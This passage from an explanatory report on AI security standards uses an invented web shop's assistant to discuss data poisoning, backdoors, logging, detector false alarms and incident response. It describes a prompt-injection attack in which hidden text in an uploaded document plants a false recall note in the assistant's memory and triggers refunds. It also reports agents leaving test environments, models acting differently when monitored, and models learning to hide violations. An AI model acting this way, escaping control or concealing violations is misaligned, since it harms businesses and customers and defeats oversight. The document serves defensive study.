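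Its record-keeping rules are stricter than ETSI's. Providers must record the web address of data from a website, and the name, source organisation and contract or licence of a dataset from an outside organisation. They must attach similar information to individual samples and keep any record of origin that a sample already carries, so the original web address should be preserved when someone builds a new dataset from an old one. They must also label each batch of data during training so that they can trace its content.

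The rule on poisoned data is weaker. Providers *should* test their data for poisoning and repair or filter what they find. The State Administration for Market Regulation describes two kinds of poisoning. One uses large amounts of wrongly labelled or irrelevant data to make the whole model worse, and the other uses examples with a particular feature to cause particular errors. Detecting either kind is an optional item in the assessment, so a provider can pass without testing for them.

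The second standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers labelling, in which people write model answers, rank them or attach categories to data. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could get themselves hired as contractors for this work. The standard lists data poisoning among the problems it addresses, and its rules resemble a bank's precautions against dishonest staff. The person who labels an item can't also review it. A reviewer has to approve every label meant to make the model safer, and if more than 5% of these labels fail, the organisation discards the whole batch. Corrections must show who made the original label, who changed it and when, and labellers who leave lose their access.

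A reviewer may still miss a well-disguised poisoned example. But if the shop's data company later discovered that someone had bribed a labeller, it could use the logs to find everything that labeller had worked on. Such logs seem the most practical protection against poisoning in any of the documents, because they don't depend on anyone recognising a harmful example by reading it.

The third standard covers generative AI services as a whole. SAC requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to deal with any they find. The suggested assessment checks whether the provider has a method and keeps records of using it, but not whether the method works. This is a serious gap because today's detectors are limited.

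| Subject | ETSI | NSA and partners (all advice) | Chinese standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of web data | General record required; address and date recommended | Signed ledger of origins and changes | Web address required |
| Bought data of unknown origin | Assess the risk and the seller | Strongly consider requiring a certificate | Don't use it unless the seller vouches for its source, with evidence |
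| Search for poison | Checks required, but no method given | Look for anomalies before every training run | Recommended; optional in the assessment |
| Backdoors in the finished model | No specific provision | Test the model for security flaws | Regular inspection required |

The shop's inventory lists the original source of the purchased conversations as unknown. A provider following SAC's standard couldn't use them unless the data company supplied the missing commitments and evidence. Under ETSI's standard, the shop could probably use them after assessing the risk.

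### What a sample of 4,000 can find

The Chinese standards also include a numerical test of training data, which dates from SAC's technical document TC260-003 of February 2024. Providers had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% of them had to be acceptable. They also had to check at least 10% of all the data with keywords, classification models and similar tools, with a pass rate of 98%. The 2025 standard on services keeps these numbers in an appendix of reference methods and applies them separately to text, images, audio and video. The training-data standard uses the same numbers in its assessment.

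Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 of the 100 million documents in a dataset. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 documents contains at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^4,000, or about 1%.

| Sample | Documents checked | Poisoned documents expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check in the standards | 4,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance | 1.2 million | 3 | 95% |
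| Automated check of 10% | 10 million | 25 | Almost 100% |

One person reading 1.2 million documents at a minute each would take about ten years. Even if a poisoned document is drawn, the reader has to recognise it. Up to 160 of the 4,000 items can fail without affecting the result, so one suspicious document would change nothing unless somebody decided to investigate it.

The automated check would almost certainly cover some of the poisoned data, but its tools screen for other problems. SAC lists 31 risks for the tests, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. A trigger followed by random words would probably pass, as it is neither unlawful nor offensive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the draft of the training-data standard counted censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of "safety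 and security".

The sample is a sensible size for its actual purpose. If 5% of a dataset were unlawful, the manual check would find 200 bad items on average, and the dataset would have about a 0.2% chance of passing. A percentage limit is reasonable for content that does harm roughly in proportion to its quantity, but it works poorly for backdoors because the number of examples seems to matter much more than their share of the dataset.

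Sampling is more useful for the shop's small fine-tuning dataset. If it bought 20,000 conversations and 250 were poisoned, a random sample of 200 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. Recognising it would still be difficult, because a conversation in which a customer complains twice and gets a refund looks like good service. The pattern appears only when someone compares many conversations. The shop could count how often a second complaint led to a refund and ask the data company about anything odd.

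### What the records are good for

Suppose a security firm reports that an attacker bought an expired cookery website on 10 June and filled it with poisoned pages. The laboratory that made Heron finds in its records that it collected 4,000 pages from that site in May and 300 in August. Only the 300 are suspect, because they were collected after the attacker bought the site. Without the pages' addresses, the laboratory wouldn't know whether it had used the site at all, and without the collection dates it would have to suspect all 4,300 pages. It therefore matters that ETSI recommends recording addresses and dates but doesn't require it.

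The records would need little storage. An address and a date take up perhaps 200 bytes, so records for 100 million documents would fit in about 20 gigabytes. A developer should also keep the text as it was collected, because the attacker may since have restored the harmless pages. A search by address may miss copies of the poisoned text on other websites, so the laboratory should also search for the text itself.

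Finding the suspect pages may also let a developer read the backdoor's trigger in them instead of guessing it. The developer can then test within minutes whether the model reacts to the trigger. If the poison had no effect, as with the 100 documents in the experiment, the developer may not need to retrain.

### What repair costs

Repair is easy before training, because the developer only has to delete the suspect documents. Deleting them after training protects only future models. For a model that already has a backdoor, SAC suggests fine-tuning or machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular examples without retraining the model from scratch.

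The evidence that further training removes backdoors is mixed. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they couldn't explain the differences. A developer that tries this should keep testing with the known trigger, though it may still miss a second trigger it doesn't know about.

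The developer could also go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the poisoned data. This works well if all the poison was in a dataset added near the end of training, and batch labels like those in the Chinese standard would show where to restart. If the poison was spread evenly, the developer would have to repeat nearly all the training to start from a completely clean copy, because with 250 poisoned documents placed at random, the first one appears on average after 0.4% of training.

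The last resort is to train the model again from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²² calculations for the largest model in the 250-document experiment. Retraining that model would cost about $42,000 on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rent for $3 an hour. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would cost 100 times more, or about $4.2 million. The developer would also have to repeat the safety training and all the tests. Retraining therefore costs much more for larger models, even though an attacker may still need only about 250 documents to poison them.

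How much work the shop itself has to do depends on where the poison was. If it was in the purchased conversations, the shop can remove them and repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy of Heron, if it kept one. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state" but doesn't require it. If the poison was in Heron's training data, the shop can't retrain the model itself. It would have to switch to a different model or wait for the laboratory to release a repaired version, and then fine-tune and test the assistant again.

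## What does it take to monitor and maintain an AI system in use?

Even a model with clean training data needs attention once customers are using it. Researchers discover flaws, attackers try new wording, staff change settings and the laboratory releases newer models. The table shows an invented month in the use of the shop's assistant, with the matching provisions from ETSI's standard.

| Day | Event | ETSI provision | Force |
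|---|---|---|---|
| 1 onward | The assistant serves customers | Log system and user actions (Principle 12) | Required |
| 1 onward | Staff review alerts and trends | Analyse logs and monitor performance (Principle 12) | Recommended |
| 9 | An employee edits the system prompt | Keep a log of such changes (Principle 8) | Recommended |
| 12 | A student reports a flaw | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (Principle 6) | Required |
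| 13 | The model has no repair yet | Have contingency plans (Principle 11) | Required |
| 20 | The shop prepares a new model | Tell users before the update (Principle 7) | Required |
| 21–28 | The shop tests the new model | Test major updates as new versions (Principle 11) | Recommended |
| 30 | The shop retires the old model | Involve data custodians and delete securely (Principle 13) | Required |

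Logging is the only requirement in Principle 12. A shop that stored its logs and never opened them would comply with it.

### What to log

A web server's log typically records the time, the visitor's address, the page requested and whether the request succeeded. If the assistant pays a refund it shouldn't have, that log shows only a successful request. An investigator needs at least five more pieces of information.

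| Field | Invented entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | returns-assistant 1.2, with its hash | Whether the fault began with a new model |
| System prompt | Version 14, in use since day 9 | Whether a recent edit caused the fault |
| Retrieved documents | An uploaded receipt and one order record | Where a hidden instruction came from |
| Tool calls | Order search, then a $40 refund | What the assistant actually did |
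| Identity | Account "returns-agent", acting for customer 8812 | Whether a person or the assistant acted, and with whose permissions |

ETSI's standard doesn't list any fields. Megas and colleagues add the settings used when the model runs, such as the threshold at which a detector raises an alert. They also recommend tracking an AI system's network traffic separately, so that a team can tell whether a human or the AI started an action. The shop couldn't tell the two apart if the assistant worked through an employee's account.

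The log of prompt changes is useful on day 9, when an employee shortens the system prompt and accidentally deletes the sentence that sends large refund requests to staff. The implementation guide ETSI (2025) published in May suggests recording each change, its date and who made it. It also suggests an alert whenever someone edits a prompt that contains safety rules. With that alert, the shop could restore the sentence the same day.

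Much of the information in an AI system's logs is private. ETSI's guide advises chatbot operators to record details such as times, session numbers and response times, but to avoid keeping full prompts and replies unless they are anonymised or explicitly needed for troubleshooting. This protects customers, but it could remove the evidence of a prompt injection, which is the text itself. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents pointed out the same conflict. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may then update its log-management guidance, but it has set no deadline.

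Storage is a smaller problem for the shop. If the assistant handles 2,000 requests a day, and each takes up 50 kilobytes with its full text and documents, a year of logs would fill about 37 gigabytes. Storing them would cost less than a dollar a month at $0.02 per gigabyte. A service with a million requests a day would need about 18 terabytes, which would cost $365 a month, and software that can search the logs quickly would add to that.

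The greater drawback is that the log becomes a second copy of the customers' data. A thief who stole a year of full conversations would get around the access limit on the order database. A reasonable compromise is to keep the basic fields for a year, as in the guide's chatbot example, and the full text for perhaps 30 days in an encrypted store that very few people can open. The shop would keep conversations longer if they were connected with an alert. It would still lose some evidence if someone reported a backdoor months later.

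Removing names may not be enough to protect customers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. Their NIST report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, so it is better evidence of the problems practitioners face than of how common each one is. They also describe the problem of logs scattered across many machines. The shop could give each request a number and record it on the model server, in the database and in the refund system, so that staff can match the log entries for that request.

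### Why most alerts are false

The shop's staff can't read every conversation, so they rely on a detector to flag possible prompt injections. Suppose a large service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. Staff then receive 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of the alerts are real.

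Reviewing the alerts at three minutes each would take about 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff would probably start closing alerts without reading them. A detector that caught every attack would hardly help, because it would add only one real alert to the total.

The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 2,000 requests a day and the same proportion of attacks, it would get about 20 false alerts a day and one real alert every five days. An employee could review each day's alerts in an hour, but after a hundred false alerts, they might easily dismiss the real one.

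A seller could truthfully describe the same detector as much more reliable, because in a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99% of its alerts will be real. Buyers should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic like their own. A shop's customers write things like "ignore my last message, the parcel has arrived", which a detector trained on other conversations might mistake for an attack.

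The shop can measure the false-alarm rate itself by running the detector without acting on the results. Staff need to check only the messages it flags. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the shop would need about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, which is 15 days of traffic.

Missed attacks are much harder to count, because they are among all the messages that nobody flagged. The shop can test the detector with its own attacks, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack the shop thought of.

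### Better alerts and less damage

The next table shows how the large service's alerts would change under different arrangements. The added error rates are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Detector with 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Original detector, then a second check that keeps 95% of real alerts and 2% of false ones | 94 | 200 | 32% |
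| Alert only when the database refuses a forbidden request | 80 | 10 | 89% |

The second check makes the workload manageable, but the service now misses six attacks a day instead of one. The calculation also assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the word "ignore", the second might remove only half of the false alerts, and fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts would be real attacks.

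The last row assumes that 80 of the 100 attacks make the assistant try to read a record it isn't allowed to see, and that only one harmless request in 100,000 does so by accident. Alerts on these attempts are more reliable because they depend on what the assistant tried to do, not on how a message sounds. They are also less urgent, because the database has already refused access. The other 20 attacks might misuse something the assistant is allowed to do, such as issue a small refund, so the service still needs a limit on refunds.

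Counting alerts per customer can help too. If harmless messages set off the detector independently 1% of the time, a customer who sends ten messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false alert, but only about a 0.01% chance of three or more. In practice, three or more are likelier than this because false alerts tend to cluster, as some people write in ways that set off the detector. A rule that waits for three alerts would also miss an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt.

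Limiting the number of attempts makes repeated attacks less likely to succeed. If an attack works 1% of the time, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success, while ten attempts have about 10%. ETSI requires developers who offer a programming interface to outside customers to protect it from attack, and gives such limits as an example. The guide extends the idea to a chatbot's web page. Attackers can open more accounts to get around a limit, so the shop might also limit new accounts more strictly.

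Not every alert needs a person to review it. The system could disable the assistant's refund function for the rest of a flagged conversation and pass any refund request to staff. This would affect about 1% of honest requests, and most of those customers wouldn't notice because they weren't asking for a refund.

### Noticing that behaviour has changed

Some problems show up only when staff compare many conversations. ETSI recommends monitoring performance for sudden and gradual changes that could affect security. The shop first needs a record of normal behaviour to detect these changes. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners lack established ways to set such baselines or decide how large a deviation should trigger a review.

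Suppose 4% of the shop's 2,000 daily requests normally end in a refund. That makes 80 refunds a day, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 106. If the true rate rose to 5%, or 100 refunds a day, a daily alarm set at 106 would go off on only about a quarter of days. A weekly alarm set at 630 would almost certainly go off, because the expected weekly total would rise from 560 to 700. The shop should therefore check daily totals for sudden changes and weekly totals for slower ones.

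A rise in refunds may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty batch of kettles. Staff can use the log to check whether the rise began with a new model, a new prompt or a particular product. Even the weekly total wouldn't reveal a backdoor that someone used five times a week, so staff should also read a few refund conversations chosen at random.

ETSI's guide is inconsistent about monitoring chatbots for declining performance. It suggests that operators track how often customers need a human, because this can show that the chatbot is slowly getting worse. But in the guide's chatbot example for drift detection, the operator takes no action because the system doesn't train on users' prompts. An unchanged model can still perform worse when customers start asking about new products or attackers find new wording, so the operator should still track how often customers need a human.

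ETSI also recommends monitoring a model's internal states where this would help against security threats. The chatbot operator in the guide's example doesn't do this because another company runs the model. The shop, which runs its own model, could use a method like SpecGuard to watch for active backdoors.

Rao and colleagues also cite the concern that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing or monitoring it. Regular test questions should therefore look like real customer messages and arrive at ordinary times of day.

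### A stranger reports a flaw

On day 12, a student emails the shop to report that an uploaded receipt with hidden text got the student's own account a $40 refund for a toaster that had arrived safely. The student knew where to write because the shop had published a vulnerability disclosure policy, which ETSI requires of both developers and system operators. The guide says such a policy should explain how to report a flaw and how soon the organisation will acknowledge and resolve it. In one of its examples, the organisation commits to responding within 48 hours.

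The policy for reporting flaws should explicitly cover the model's behaviour. Rao and colleagues write that a participant in NIST's workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw. A student with the same doubt who finds a way to make the model misbehave might post it online instead of reporting it.

The shop first tries to reproduce the attack with the same model version, system prompt and receipt. One attempt isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the attack works 10% of the time, 30 attempts have about a 96% chance of at least one success. If the logs show that somebody has already exploited the flaw, the shop should start its incident response plan.

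Testing a repair takes even more attempts. If the attack fails 30 times in a row afterwards, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The shop would need about 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. That result would apply only to this receipt, and an attacker could try another wording.

A weakness in a model can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code. Undoing a recent change may not help either because, as Megas and colleagues note, earlier versions may have the same weakness. They add that a resistant model may be difficult to create and deploy.

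ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have plans for reducing the risk when they can't. On day 13, the shop stops the assistant from paying refunds in any conversation with an uploaded document and sends those cases to staff. It also reports the flaw to the laboratory that made Heron, the parent model, because other companies' assistants may react to the same receipt.

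Sotiropoulos gives a similar example in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the British forerunner of ETSI's guide. After a prompt injection attack, an organisation switches off its chatbot's email function and explains the change to its staff. Removing a function is often the fastest fix, and it stops any such attack that depends on that function, however it is worded.

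### Patching the software around the model

The shop can repair the software that runs the model as it would any other software. ETSI's guide gives an example schedule that allows 48 hours to fix critical flaws in outside components, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for low-risk ones. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an organisation that updates a chatbot's packages every week. Weekly updates alone would miss the 48-hour limit whenever a critical fix came out the day after an update, so the shop needs a separate procedure for urgent fixes.

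The schedule also conflicts with PyPI's advice to wait about three days before installing a new release. When a critical fix can't wait that long, the shop could install it after checking that it matches the project's source code and an official security notice. If the shop can't check in time, it could disconnect the affected part until the check is done.

AI makes fast patching more important. Megas and colleagues give software maintenance their lowest priority for protecting AI systems but their highest for resisting attackers who use AI, because those attackers could target poorly maintained code. Defenders can use similar tools to find flaws first, but each flaw they find creates another update to install. A business that spends half an hour testing each of 40 updates a month needs 20 hours. Three times as many updates would take 60 hours, more than a week of one employee's time.

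A shop in that position will miss its deadlines unless it automates most of the testing. ETSI's guide recommends automatic updates and tests that check whether existing functions still work. The shop should also consider who can reach each flaw. A moderate flaw in the program that opens customers' receipts may deserve attention before a critical one in a tool that only two employees can use. A flaw that attackers are already exploiting may need to be fixed in less than 48 hours.

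### Installing a new model

On day 20, the laboratory releases Heron 2.2, which is supposed to resist hidden instructions better. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and run new security tests. It doesn't define "major", but replacing the parent model clearly qualifies. The old test results don't carry over, because even if the new model resists the student's receipt, an attack that failed against the old model may succeed against the new one. Staff also chose the system prompt and the alarm thresholds to suit the old model.

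The shop checks the laboratory's signature, repeats its fine-tuning and runs all its tests again, including the one with the student's receipt. It then lets the new assistant answer copies of real requests without sending the replies or paying any refunds. This lets the shop see how the two versions differ before a mistake can do any harm. The copies contain private data, so they need the same protection as the originals.

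Next, the new version serves 5% of requests for a week, or 700 requests. At a 4% refund rate, the shop would expect about 28 refunds. It would easily notice if that number doubled, but a rise to 5% would mean only about seven extra refunds, which could be chance. A gradual launch can therefore catch large failures early, but the shop has to keep watching for smaller ones afterwards.

ETSI requires operators to tell users in an accessible way before updating a model, but sets no minimum notice. The guide suggests giving users at least a month's notice and a chance to try the new version. That suits a business that has built its own tools around the assistant. But if the update fixes a serious flaw, waiting a month gives attackers more time to exploit it, so the shop would do better to give short notice and explain why.

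### When the provider changes the model

If the shop rented its model, the provider could replace the model at any time. The shop's prompt and code would stay the same, but the assistant might start approving more refunds. ETSI recommends that developers help operators prepare for such changes. For example, developers could offer early access or versioned interfaces, which let a customer keep using a particular version, but ETSI doesn't require either.

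The shop should therefore choose a provider that offers fixed versions, and request one by its full name instead of asking for the latest model. It should also record the version that the provider reports with each reply. The provider will eventually withdraw the fixed version and the shop will have to switch to another, so the contract should specify how much notice customers get.

Megas and colleagues give the monitoring of outside providers their highest rank, but say that the methods are the same for AI as for other services. That seems too optimistic, because ordinary monitoring shows whether a service is running and how fast it responds, and may miss a change in the model's answers. The shop could detect such a change by sending the same 200 test requests every day. If the assistant normally handles 190 of them correctly, a drop to 180 would be unlikely by chance.

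The shop also needs a fallback. ETSI's guide suggests a second provider that is already connected, a model on the organisation's own computers, or prewritten replies. Prewritten replies would be enough for many delivery questions, and no one could exploit them to get a refund. The shop should keep its access and refund limits in its own database and payment system, where they continue to work whichever model it uses.

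### Retiring the old version

By day 30, the new assistant handles every request. When an organisation retires a model or system, Principle 13 requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable" data and configuration details. The shop is the custodian of its order records, but it should probably also consult the company that sold it the training conversations, because their contract may say what happens to that data.

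An operator retiring an AI assistant needs to delete the model from the live server, along with any copies in backups and on employees' computers, because the fine-tuned weights may contain traces of real customers' conversations. The operator also needs to remove the assistant's service account and access keys, because an attacker could use a forgotten account that nobody monitors.

But the shop shouldn't delete everything on day 30. It may need to return to the old version if the new one fails, and investigators may want to test the model trained on the purchased conversations if someone later finds that they were poisoned. ETSI's guide tells chatbot operators to delete all conversation logs when they retire the whole system, although it also gives the example of keeping chat records for a year. The shop is replacing only one version, so it can keep the logs until their normal deletion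 date. It could keep one encrypted copy of the old model offline for perhaps six months, with a named person responsible for deleting it. The hashes and the inventory entry contain no customer data, so the shop can keep them indefinitely.

Principle 13 also requires organisations that transfer or share ownership of a model or its training data to involve the data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". ETSI presumably means that they should delete any copies they no longer have a right to keep, since the literal wording would require a shop that agreed to share its assistant with a partner to destroy the model it was about to share. The two companies should state in their contract which copies the shop has to delete.

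## What should happen when an AI system is attacked or acts outside its instructions?

Incident response is the work of stopping the harm, finding the cause and getting back to normal. NIST's guidance on it for all kinds of computer systems is SP 800-61. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks (or is about to break) the law or an organisation's security or acceptable use policies. An AI assistant that breaks a security policy can therefore cause an incident even if nobody attacked it.

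Nelson and colleagues organise incident response around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as deciding who may shut down a service, listing assets and making backups. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. When the guide's previous edition came out in 2012, most incidents were over within a day or two, and teams drew their lessons at the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so in many cases teams should share lessons as they learn them. The new edition leaves out detailed instructions for each step because they vary too much between technologies and go out of date too quickly.

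### An attack on the shop

Suppose the shop's assistant keeps a shared file of notes on product faults, which it reads before answering questions. On a Saturday afternoon, a customer uploads a warranty document with hidden text that causes the assistant to add a false note to the file. According to the note, the shop has recalled a $40 kettle and owners can get a refund without returning it. The customer claims a refund in a new conversation, then mentions the offer on a bargain-hunting website. After the student's report, the shop had stopped the assistant from paying refunds in any conversation with an uploaded document, but that doesn't block these refunds because the people asking about the kettle haven't uploaded anything.

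The shop normally pays three or four refunds an hour. At 21:40 an alarm goes off because it has refunded 24 kettles in the past hour. Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring an incident when events meet predefined criteria. The shop's criterion is more than 20 refunds in an hour, which is sensible because the employee on duty can't yet tell whether the cause is an attack, a malfunction or a real fault in the kettles. Conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection altogether, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Here the assistant is using its own account to do something it is allowed to do.

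The employee has to decide how much to switch off. The shop is now paying out 36 refunds an hour, or $1,440. Turning off only the refund function would make three or four honest customers an hour wait for staff, while turning off the whole assistant would leave about 83 requests an hour unanswered. The employee turns off refunds at 21:55, after the shop has paid out $1,320 for 33 kettles.

That choice is easier with preparation. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without stopping the business, and what harm doing nothing would cause. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may shut down much more than they need to.

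An agent can also be harder to contain than an infected computer. ExecutiveGov notes that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent works through several connected services. If the shop only disconnected the model's server, anyone who had copied the key to the assistant's payment system account could still use it, so the shop should suspend that account too.

### Evidence that can't be reproduced

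Containing an incident can destroy evidence. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises responders to make copies first. That order is right for clearing the assistant's memory, which would delete the false note. The refund function is an exception, because turning it off deletes nothing and each minute of delay costs $24. The employee therefore turns it off first, then copies the notes, the conversations, the uploaded document and the details of the model and system prompt before anyone cleans up.

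A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an investigator may not be able to recreate the failure. CoSAI therefore considers it essential to keep the original output. Suppose the shop sends the document to a copy of the assistant 20 times, and the copy writes the false note six times. The shop then knows that the document can cause the false note, but only the stored output and the logs can show that it did so on Saturday.

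The shop might use another AI model to search thousands of conversations for clues, but CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools too. The evidence contains the hidden text, so the shop should run the search in an isolated environment, with a model that can't pay refunds or change records.

If the shop rented its model, the provider would hold some of the evidence, such as the exact model version and the decisions of its own filters. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop wanted contracts to cover incident notices, audit rights and access to evidence. Without such a contract, the shop should at least ask the provider on the first day to keep its records, since the provider may otherwise delete them on its usual schedule. Nelson and colleagues also point out that a provider may notice an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across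 all its customers.

### Restoring a known good state

A known good state is a version of the system that the organisation has reason to trust. For the assistant, this includes the weights, the system prompt, the notes, the documents it can search and its permissions. Reinstalling the model would not remove the attack, because it survives in the notes. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) reports a Center for Internet Security warning that injected instructions can persist in stored data across sessions and reach other applications.

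The shop could delete the false note or restore Friday's file, which would also remove Saturday's genuine notes. Nelson and colleagues recommend considering speed, precision and reliability in such choices, and checking a backup for signs of compromise before using it. If the assistant wrote 60 notes on Saturday, an employee could check them in about an hour. The shop therefore restores Friday's file and puts back the notes that pass. This works only if the assistant couldn't alter the backup. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Help Net Security, 2026), which gives advice from staff at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends keeping backups where an agent's credentials can't reach them.

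The incident would be harder to resolve if the note weren't the cause. Investigators can check by repeating the conversations on a copy of the system and removing one possible cause at a time. If the refunds stop once the false note is gone, the note caused them. If they continue with clean notes and an earlier system prompt but stop with the unmodified Heron model, the shop has to suspect the conversations it bought for fine-tuning. Each comparison needs many attempts, and the unmodified Heron may behave differently for reasons unrelated to tampering.

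If the fine-tuning data caused the fault, every backup of the shop's own model may have the same fault, so none is a known good state. The shop would have to fine-tune Heron again without the suspect data. In the meantime, it could use its prewritten replies and leave refunds to staff.

### Telling people and learning from it

The assistant has also told customers something false. The shop searches its logs for every conversation that used the note and finds 70 customers, more than twice the number who got a refund. Some of them may have thrown away a good kettle. On Sunday morning the shop tells all 70 that there is no recall and informs the kettle's manufacturer. Most of those who got refunds acted honestly, so the shop may well let them keep the money. The shop also reports the attack to the laboratory that made Heron, as with the student's receipt. Laws on reporting incidents may set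 additional deadlines.

ETSI recommends that developers and system operators support end-users and affected entities during and after an incident, and agree the process in contracts with end-users. Agreeing a process by contract is more practical with a business customer than with someone who buys one kettle. The shop could briefly explain the process in its terms of sale.

CoSAI suggests holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. The shop's main weakness was that the assistant could turn a stranger's text into a note that it used with every later customer. An employee now approves each new note, and the shop adds the document to its regular tests.

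### ETSI's two plans

ETSI requires developers and system operators to "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan for their AI system. Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI. ETSI recommends, but does not require, being able to restore a known good state and making sure that contracts with cloud companies support these duties. An operator could therefore have the required, tested recovery plan but no trusted version of the system to restore.

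ETSI doesn't define how or how often to test the plans, so having staff read them through in a single meeting might be enough to meet the standard. CoSAI suggests discussing a hypothetical attack every quarter and practicing technical tasks. The most useful test for the shop would be to time an employee restoring the assistant from backup, using the written plan and a spare computer. If the plan allows two hours and the employee needs nine, the shop can fix the problem before a real attack.

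### Guidance for AI incidents

CoSAI's framework mainly covers what happens inside one organisation. It makes model providers responsible for the model and its infrastructure, and their customers responsible for prompts, application filters and detecting incidents. The shop runs its own model, so it is also responsible for most of the providers' infrastructure work.

CISA's 2025 collaboration playbook covers cooperation between organisations, particularly what companies can voluntarily tell the agency and each other about attacks on AI. The shop would get more use from CoSAI's framework on Saturday night, then from the playbook on Monday, when it wants to warn others.

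CoSAI also provides sample procedures for particular attacks. For prompt injection, the response depends on where the injected instruction came from. Responders suspend the conversation if a user sent the instruction, filter the material if the system retrieved it from elsewhere, and take the agent offline if the instruction was in its configuration. The kettle attack began with a user's upload, so this procedure would suspend the attacker's conversation but leave the false note in place. CoSAI's separate procedure for poisoned memory would remove the note. The shop needs both procedures, but a tired employee could easily stop after the first.

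### When nobody told the agent to do it

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Earlier that year, several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments, in some cases affecting other organisations' systems. The practices are aimed at organisations working with highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, but they were not written for everyday uses such as a shop's AI assistant.

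The main new term is "SI control incident" ("SI" is the US government's name for AI). According to National Law Review, this is when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must use them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, if an agent tried to make a forbidden payment but failed because the bank was offline, that would probably be a near-miss.

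| Phase | Number of practices | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Limit what agents can reach, and get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 2 | Watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve evidence and stop the activity |
| Recover | 1 | Verify the controls before agents resume work |
| Report | 3 | Inform those affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

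The phases of responding to an AI incident are close to those of ordinary incident response, but recovery is more complicated when a model is still in training. The developer should avoid reinforcing the behaviour that led to the incident or making it harder to detect. For example, if the developer penalised only the violations it noticed, the model might learn to hide them.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor don't count. The kettle refunds would not be a control incident, however much they cost, because the attacker directed them through hidden text. If the assistant had started paying refunds above its limit to calm angry customers, without anyone telling it to, that might be a control incident.

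Organisations should distinguish attacks from uninstructed actions because the two need different investigations. After an attack, the organisation needs to find out how the attacker got in, whereas after an uninstructed action it needs to examine the agent's training and the task it was given. Counting them together would also hide how often agents exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement.

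The distinction is difficult to apply during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, which argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown then. Investigators have only an account, its permissions and a list of actions. BeyondTrust sells products for managing accounts and permissions, so it has an interest in this view, but the kettle case supports it, since nobody at the shop knew about the hidden text at 21:40. It is better to classify the incident after the investigation, and the first response shouldn't depend on the classification.

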